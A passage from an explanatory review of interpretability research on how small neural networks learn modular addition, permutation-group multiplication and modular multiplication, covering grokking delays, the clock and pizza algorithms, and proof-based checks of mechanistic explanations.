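logit(*c*) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine is at most 1, and every term reaches 1 when *c* is the right answer.

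The last step is easy for a network because cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are fixed numbers for each candidate and can serve as weights. The middle step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a transformer mostly adds. Attention can multiply, since a head multiplies the values it copies by attention weights that also depend on the input. Two of this network's heads do this, each at a single frequency, while the other two mostly amplify the embeddings.

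MLP neurons can multiply too, because the bend in their activation function has a similar effect to squaring, and (*u* + *v*)² contains the product 2*uv*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network without attention on addition modulo 23, using the standard ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When they replaced ReLU with a square or an absolute value after training, every answer was still right. When they used *x* or *x*³ instead, which lack the symmetric bend of those two functions, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance. Some networks combine the waves differently, using the pizza algorithm described in the next section.

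To compute 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the algorithm represents 3 as three sevenths of a turn and 5 as five sevenths. These add up to eight sevenths, which is one full turn plus one seventh, the position of 1. At frequency *k*, the score of candidate *c* is cos(2π*k*(8 − *c*)/7).

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
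| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With all three frequencies, it scores at least 3.5 higher than every other candidate, because a wrong candidate that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

With a single frequency, the right answer's lead over the next-best candidate shrinks as *P* grows. Modulo 113, the lead is only 0.0015, so the network would need very large weights to give that answer a high probability. This network uses five of the 56 distinct frequencies. With equal weights, those five would give the right answer a score of 5 and every other candidate at most about 2.6.

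### Four lines of evidence

If the network works with waves, its weights and activations should rise and fall regularly as *a* or *b* increases. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues called the key frequencies. The attention weights and the neurons' activations were also periodic.

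The weights from the MLP to the logits have the structure that the algorithm predicts. All but a residual of less than 0.55% of their norm lies in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along these directions, cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP activations. The algorithm's formula for the logits, with five fitted coefficients αₖ, explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits (113 candidate answers for each of the 12,769 input pairs).

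Individual neurons are nearly as regular. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing these neurons with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network needs anything the formula leaves out. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. The improvements are small in absolute terms, because the loss was already about 0.0000002 and every answer was right, but they suggest that most of what the formula leaves out is noise.

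This account of modular addition is much more complete than any that researchers have given of a game-playing network. It covers the computation as well as the representation, and the researchers could check it on every possible input. They found the same algorithm in four more networks with different random starting weights, each using a different set of three or four key frequencies.

### Progress behind a flat curve

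Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training, when test accuracy showed no sign of it. They defined two progress measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed from the logits. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a network that has merely memorised its training data, since memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

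| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | begins to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually comes to rely on the trigonometric circuit for its training examples too, though its accuracy on them doesn't change. The weights shrink throughout this phase, then much faster during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. Test accuracy jumps only at this last stage of a gradual process, because the leftover memorisation had been interfering with a circuit that already worked.

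Researchers can calculate these measures only if they know which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found similar hidden progress with a different training method, which takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is. They trained 20 feed-forward networks on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a range they had chosen in advance. Throughout this range, every network answered all its training questions correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen questions rose from zero to above 90%.

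They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training questions. It passed 90% on the unseen questions more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the hidden features were good enough for generalisation before the network used them properly.

### Why waves, and why these ones

He et al. tracked the frequencies inside each neuron from the start of training. With small starting weights, a neuron begins with a random mixture of all frequencies, which then grow independently. A frequency grows faster if it is already strong, and if its phase (the position of the wave's peak) in the neuron's output weights is close to twice its phase in the input weights. Small early advantages therefore widen until the neuron has a single frequency. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency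 wins. In a network with 512 neurons trained modulo 23, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

One neuron alone gives a poor answer, because its output mixes the right wave with others that depend on its phase. Neurons with the same frequency and different phases cancel most of this noise. For an idealised network with squaring neurons that are spread evenly over all frequencies and phases, He and colleagues proved that the logit of *c* is proportional to

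−1 + (*P*/2)·[*c* = *a* + *b*] + (*P*/4)·([*c* = 2*a*] + [*c* = 2*b*]),

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo *P* and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the answer 1 scores 2.5. The candidates 6 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 5 + 5) score 0.75, and all the others score −1. So even a perfect vote leaves two false peaks, but they are too low to change the answer.

This analysis takes the waves as its starting point. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive them from the training data instead. If we fix *a*, the right answer is always *b* shifted around the circle by *a* places. Waves are the patterns that such a shift leaves intact apart from their phase. Early in training, when the weights are small, the data affects the weights mainly through these shifts, so each frequency evolves separately. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the strengths of one frequency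 in a neuron's weights for *a*, for *b* and for the answer. When the phases line up, the first strength changes roughly as

d*A*/d*t* ≈ κ*BC* − λ*A*,

where κ is a constant and λ is the weight decay, and the equations for *B* and *C* have the same form. The three strengths reinforce one another while weight decay wears them down. A frequency has to start strong enough to outgrow the decay, and most neurons fail to reach this threshold and shrink towards zero.

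Experiments by Wang and colleagues show the threshold. They trained a network on 80% of the table and gave a tenth of the training questions random labels. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, and got no unseen question right. With moderate weight decay, it generalised and ignored the random labels. With the strongest weight decay, it failed to learn.

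Both theories concern feed-forward networks with small starting weights, and they are most exact early in training. They explain much of why the features are waves, but less of why test accuracy takes so long to rise.

### How long the delay lasts

One early explanation of delayed generalisation was based on the overall size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that training loss plotted against this size is typically L-shaped, while test loss is U-shaped. Large weights therefore fit the training data but generalise badly, and a network that starts with large weights generalises only after they shrink. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

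Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the idea into a formula. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a roughly constant fraction at each step, so the time to get from one size to another depends on the logarithm of their ratio:

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(*V*mem / *V*gen)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, and *V*mem and *V*gen are the sums of squared weights after memorisation and after generalisation. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with learning rate and weight decay much as the formula predicts. Forecasts of the delay made with the formula at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average.

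The formula works for networks trained with weight decay, but shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation. The million-step run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay at all, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which delayed generalisation persists without it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports a feed-forward network that learned modular addition late under a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, while the sum of their squares went up. (The transformers of Nanda and colleagues never generalised under a penalty of this kind, so the details of training matter.)

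The proof of the formula also assumes that the network's output is nearly linear in its weights once the network has memorised the data. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) checked a similar approximation on a single run modulo 17 and found that it becomes less accurate over long stretches of training, probably because the features keep changing.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, changed the direction of the weights while keeping their size the same. Their main task was combining rearrangements of five objects, which is related to modular addition but harder. From the task alone, they calculated a small subspace of the embeddings that the solution needs. For modular addition, this subspace is spanned by the cosine and sine of a frequency. Networks generalised after a median of 64,050 steps without this constraint, and after 150 steps when the researchers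 confined the embeddings to the subspace from the start.

At step 5,000, they also rotated the embeddings of networks that had memorised the data but not yet generalised, moving them partway towards the subspace. This cut the remaining delay by a factor of 2.2. A rotation leaves the size of the weights unchanged, so size alone can't determine the delay. In a further set of runs, weight decay accounted for most of the difference between delays of 45,700 and 137,600 steps. The simplest reading is that the delay depends on how far the network starts from a solution, and that weight decay strongly affects how fast it gets there.

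Because this method requires knowing the answer in advance, it can be used to study grokking but not to avoid it. For addition, it also doesn't fully determine what the network learns. Modulo 113, each of the 56 frequencies would work equally well, and which ones a network ends up with probably depends on its random starting weights, as in the lottery described by He and colleagues.

Chance also affects the delay. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 five times with identical settings but different random starting weights. Four of the networks generalised after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not generalise within the 400,000 steps allowed. Their finding that four-layer networks consistently fail to generalise holds only for one choice of settings, since five wider ones trained with a higher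 learning rate and less weight decay all generalised. The timing of weight decay also affects the delay. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a transformer learned addition modulo 67 by about step 700 with constant weight decay, but only around step 3,500 when weight decay was limited to part of training.

### Where in the network the change happens

One hypothesis is that grokking is a shift from parts of the transformer that memorise to parts that generalise. *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) tests a recent prediction of this kind, that the MLPs memorise first and attention takes over later. Yang trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47. Just before and just after each network generalised, Yang replaced the activations of the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs with average values, in every possible combination, to calculate how much each component contributed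 to the predictions. Yang then measured how each contribution changed between the two points and subtracted the change in a matched network trained on too little data to generalise.

The embeddings, attention and MLPs all became more useful for unseen questions, by 0.99, 1.01 and 0.85 bits per question respectively. The predicted handover didn't occur, since attention already contributed more than the MLPs to the training answers when the network had only memorised them, in all 12 pairs of runs.

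The information that the parts carried changed most. In the first layer, attention gained more than the MLP, and waves at a few frequencies accounted for 67 to 92% of the difference, depending on how Yang replaced the activations. When Yang deleted these waves, predictions on unseen questions got 2.8 bits worse, nearly all because the second layer's MLP no longer received them. The figures depend on how Yang replaced activations and divided credit, but the main results held for several versions of the method. They fit the three phases above, in which a network slowly recodes what it computes while its accuracy stays flat.

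### What the tidy result depended on

Weight decay is the condition with the most evidence. Without regularisation, the networks of Nanda and colleagues memorised the data and did not form the trigonometric circuit in the time allowed. When the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, some networks generalised, but their mechanism was less simple. At a dropout rate of 20%, they used eight or nine frequencies, their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and the formula for the logits explained only 71 to 74% of the variance, compared with 95% in the main network. Networks can therefore generalise without learning a simple mechanism, though weight decay helped with both.

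The task also has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run a Fourier transform over the complete table and check their explanation on every input. The amount of training data determines whether generalisation is delayed. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalised immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The networks with plenty of data still learned the trigonometric algorithm, so the algorithm doesn't depend on grokking. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, with new random questions at every step. Questions almost never repeated, and there was no gap between training and test loss. The loss fell in several steps as the network learned the digits of the answer separately. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the network generalised only after a delay.

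Finally, the network was trained on only one task, so researchers could treat any activations outside five frequencies as noise. In a network trained on several tasks, those activations might be doing something useful. A later section covers whether language models use the same waves to add.

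## Modular arithmetic and group multiplication: competing accounts of the same networks

The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds angles on a circle, which requires multiplying waves in *a* by waves in *b*. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a slightly different architecture avoid this multiplication. They call the first method the clock and the second the pizza. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the two are really different algorithms, and have had a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations.

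### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention. Constant attention gives *a* and *b* the same fixed weight whatever their values, so the MLP receives little more than the average of their embeddings.

Both kinds of network place the numbers on circles. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the line between them, and school trigonometry gives its position:

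½(cos *w*ₖ*a* + cos *w*ₖ*b*) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)/2)

The vertical coordinate has the same form, with a sine as the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies at half the summed angle, or directly opposite if cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2) is negative. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. Doubling the angle does this, because it turns a half turn into a full one. It needs only absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The logits are then

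logit(*c*) ≈ Σₖ |cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the clock's formula with an extra factor for each frequency. The factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle it is zero: 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums differ.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the pizza's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by 0.62 at frequency 1, 0.22 at frequency 2 and 0.90 at frequency 3.

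| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.39 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.14 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.56 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.62 |

At frequency 2, where 3 and 5 are almost opposite each other, the right answer leads by only 0.08. With all three frequencies, it leads by 1.52, which is clear but smaller than the clock's 3.5. Modulo 7, any two different numbers get the same three factors in some order, so a pair that is weak at one frequency is always strong at another.

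Zhong and colleagues saw the same thing in a trained network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on *a* − *b*.

### Telling the two apart

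One test compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In the clock algorithm the response to *a* depends on where *b* is. The average similarity of the responses was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. The 99% similarity rules out the clock for the constant-attention network, but it is weak evidence for the pizza because constant attention builds in most of the symmetry.

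The logits are better evidence. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network and compared the logits for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* with the predictions of both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the clock formula explained 75%. The formulas differ only in the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, so that factor accounts for the gap.

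They then mixed ordinary and constant attention in a range of proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock, with a sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock, perhaps because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

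These comparisons include only networks whose embeddings were circular enough, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

Even the networks that average their inputs turned out to be less distinctive than they first seemed. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained transformers with constant attention and found that the clock formula fitted the complete logits of their main network better than the pizza formula did, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. The reason is a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Numbers half a turn apart on one circle coincide on a circle with twice the frequency, so this wave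 can help exactly where the main one fails. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

For the right answer, this term is positive when *a* and *b* are opposite and negative when they are equal. The total score therefore varies much less with *a* − *b*, as in a clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles but thought they contributed little to the predictions. Their test isolated one circle and so removed the extra ones, which helps explain why the pizza formula fitted so well.

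### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

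A coset is a set of numbers that differ by multiples of some divisor of the modulus. Modulo 6, the divisor 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A wave of frequency 2 has the same height at both members of each coset, so a neuron that fires only near the wave's peak detects one coset.

The numbers modulo 7 have no useful cosets, because 7 is prime. But a wave of frequency 3 modulo 7 equals 1 at 0, 0.62 at 2 and 5, and is negative everywhere else, so a neuron that fires when the wave is positive responds to {0, 2, 5}. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are neighbours when the numbers are arranged in a circle in the order the wave reaches them, here 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Reordered this way, neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks look much the same. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of neighbours,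 and several frequencies together single out one number.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, with four random frequencies modulo 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores more than 0.4 above every other candidate, out of a maximum of 4. Doubling the modulus raises the number needed by less than one. Their trained networks followed this pattern for both prime and composite moduli, except for feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no embedding table. These learn every available frequency, as the network of He and colleagues did modulo 23. Adding an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

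Many networks kept perfect accuracy when their neurons were replaced with fitted waves, across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of deeper transformers, the fit also had to include waves in *a* + *b*. This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common. Calling the inputs that activate a neuron an approximate coset adds little to that evidence, because any stretch of numbers around a wave's peak counts as one, so any neuron that follows a single wave meets the definition automatically.

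The common description also leaves out how the network gets from *a* and *b* to a wave in their sum, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Someone who knew only that a network uses approximate cosets could predict roughly how many frequencies it has, but not that, with only one circle left, one network would fail on opposite pairs and another would not. The abstraction is a coarser description that both networks satisfy, so it does not show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish them.

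### Permutations: matrices or cosets

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. Bracketing doesn't affect the result, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Small networks learn to combine permutations too.

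Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign each element *a* a matrix ρ(*a*) so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). On their account, the embeddings look up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), the MLP multiplies them, and the output weights score each candidate by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

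logit(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. If *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, ρ(*a*) is a rotation by the angle *w*ₖ*a* and the trace is 2cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case.

In a network with 128 hidden neurons trained on S₅, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. The sign representation is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, and the standard representation assigns each permutation a four-by-four matrix. Chughtai and colleagues could read ρ(*ab*), the matrix for the product, off the activations almost exactly. Removing ρ(*ab*) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) from the same activations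 had no effect. They found the same algorithm for seven groups, but which representations a network learned, and how many, varied with the random starting weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and concluded that, apart from the sign, the networks do not multiply matrices. In their main example, a neuron helps test whether applying two permutations in turn moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first moves that object to place *j*, and the second moves whatever is in place *i* to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when *i* = *j*. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second permutation as *i* goes from 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first as *j* does, so its inputs sum to zero exactly when *i* = *j*. Because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative sums, the network needs another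 neuron with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches.

The permutations that take the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. In any group, a coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside it) with one fixed element. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and the ones that contain a given permutation identify it.

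Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and found that nearly all the neurons were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which merges each neuron with its mirror image, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, a drop that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

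Much of the other evidence fits both accounts because the coset memberships and the matrices of the standard representation contain the same information. A permutation can be written as a five-by-five grid with a 1 wherever it takes an object from one place to another and a 0 elsewhere. The grid records the 25 coset memberships, and the standard representation is the same grid with its constant part removed. If weighted sums of the neurons give the memberships, then weighted sums also give the matrices. The trace is also one less than the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, so a network that counts shared cosets produces the same logits as one that multiplies matrices.

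Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two accounts. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each permutation's matrix merely swaps these vectors around. Wu and colleagues call a set like this a ρ-set. They found that each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors *b* and *b*′ from the set. For inputs *x* and *y*, it computes

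ReLU(*b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b*′),

where *a* is now a fixed direction that all 25 pairs share. Since ρ(*x*) only swaps the five vectors, the first term can take just five values, which produces the coset pattern. Both terms come from the same representation, which is what Chughtai and colleagues had noticed.

Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not said which five values a neuron should use, although a poor choice would make the inputs nearly cancel for many wrong combinations. In the new account, the shared direction *a* determines the values and makes the logit of a candidate *z* depend only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which is the identity when *z* is right.

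The account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation, although both use four-by-four matrices. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the product. With one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

### Explanations that come with a guarantee

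Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions such as swapping the two sets of embeddings, which ruined accuracy as they had predicted. But when Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results again favored that account. Such tests can provide strong evidence against an explanation but much weaker evidence for it.

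Wu and colleagues therefore tried to turn each explanation into a proof of a network's accuracy. Their program uses the weights and the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that the real logits could differ from the ideal ones. Whenever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The program has to give a valid lower bound on accuracy even when the explanation is false. It also has to be faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which would require no understanding of how the network works. The ρ-set account saves time because the right answer's lead is the same for every pair, so one run of the idealised network is enough.

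Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on S₅, all of which were perfectly accurate. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third as long as checking every pair. Most of the other networks got a bound of 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected these, they found that many did not fit the ρ-set explanation, because the direction *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the proof may be too pessimistic. They acknowledge that this may be true of their proof for the coset explanation.

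Yip and colleagues tried to give a guarantee for the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, which doesn't explain how it does so. Yip and colleagues found that a neuron whose input wave has phase φ has an output wave with phase 2φ. Adding up the neurons at one frequency then approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*w*ₖ*c* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

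Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's height and the size of its weights sets the width. If the phases are spread fairly evenly, the total is close to the integral. (For inputs where cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2) is negative, the sign inside the ReLU flips, but the integral comes out the same.)

In their main network, this approximation was off by 3 to 5% on average when they checked it on every input. Without running the inputs, they could guarantee only that the error was at most 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are informative because they are below 100%, but they are far above the real errors. The proof uses a crude worst-case limit for each rectangle and does not account for errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling. The guarantee also covers only part of what the MLP does, so it does not establish how many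 sums the network gets right.

A proof therefore requires more than a good statistical fit. An explanation can account for 99% of the variance in the logits and still fail, because the remaining 1% might change the answer for some inputs. ARC's standard for its AlgZoo networks is similarly strict. Modulo 59 there are only 3,481 pairs, so the networks' accuracy can be checked directly, and the proofs are mainly useful for showing how complete an explanation is. Proofs would be more useful for networks with too many inputs to check, but the wide gap between actual and guaranteed error in a one-layer network suggests that useful guarantees would be hard to prove.

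### Multiplication: putting the numbers in the right order

Earlier studies reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use every frequency, which made their method look much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found that this apparent messiness came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. So 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, and their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying nonzero numbers therefore means adding their exponents modulo 6. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and every prime modulus has a number whose powers cover all the nonzero remainders in this way.

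Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embeddings and none of the 512 neurons followed a single wave. When the numbers were written as powers of a primitive root and ordered by exponent, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56) and 496 neurons followed a single wave. This order comes from the task and was not fitted to the network, so it is very unlikely to have produced the regularity by chance. As with the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello, the structure was already in the network but became visible only when researchers tried a different description.

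The evidence consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations, though the four frequencies suggest an obvious one. The waves at frequencies 2, 8 and 56 have the same values for a number and its negative, because the two are 56 exponents apart and each of these waves makes a whole number of turns over that distance. Only the wave at frequency 47 distinguishes them. If the account is right, deleting that wave should make the network confuse each answer with its negative. Nguyen also reports the mechanism for ten primes, and in about 80% of random seeds modulo 113.

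This trick requires every number to have an inverse, and some numbers have none when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplication by 3 cannot be undone. The candidate 12 has no inverse either, so the matrix algorithm cannot use one to score it. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) propose that networks use local inverses instead. The paper sorts numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the class with greatest common divisor 3 contains 3, 6, 9 and 12. These four numbers form a group in which multiplying by 6 leaves each number unchanged, as multiplying by 1 normally does. The inverse of 12 in this group is 3, because 12 × 3 equals 6 modulo 15. On this account, the network first works out which class the product belongs to, then scores the candidates in that class with the matrix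 algorithm.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The embeddings of each larger class used a small share of the available frequencies, and one attention head's weights followed the boundaries between classes. Waves based on local inverses explained 99.4% of the variance in the logits for a class of two numbers, but fit worst for the largest class, which has 80 numbers, where they explained 71.2%. Chen and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, because they did not intervene on the network. Their theory covers only moduli that are not divisible by any square number above 1. Modulo 12, for instance, 2 × 2 = 4 falls outside the class of 2, so that class is not a group and has no local inverses.

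## Bracket languages: many solutions to one simple grammar

Adding two numbers or combining two permutations takes one step, but following a game takes many, because each move changes the state on which the next one acts. Formal languages let researchers study this kind of state tracking with much simpler rules than those of Othello or chess. A formal language is the set of all strings from a given alphabet that satisfy exact rules.

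In a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a string, a table δ gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where σₜ is the symbol at step *t*. An automaton with two states can track, for example, whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an even or an odd number of 1s.

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of one or more kinds of brackets. With round and curly brackets, ({}) is in the language but ({)} is not, because a closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A simple way to check a string is to keep a stack, which is a list of the open brackets. Each opening bracket goes on the end, and each closing bracket removes the last entry. The table traces the string ({()}), which has two kinds of brackets and a maximum depth of three.

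| Read so far | Stack | Depth | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | ( or { or ) |
| ( { | ( { | 2 | ( or { or } |
| ( { ( | ( { ( | 3 | ) |
| ( { | ( { | 2 | ( or { or } |
| ( { } | ( | 1 | ( or { or ) |
| ( { } ) | empty | 0 | ( or { or the end |

The next legal closing bracket depends only on the last entry of the stack. A reader still has to remember the earlier entries, because each will become the last one. A pair that has closed no longer matters, which is why the rows after two and four symbols have the same stack. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that a network that fills in the last column correctly can also judge whole strings, since a string is correct exactly when each symbol was legal in its place.

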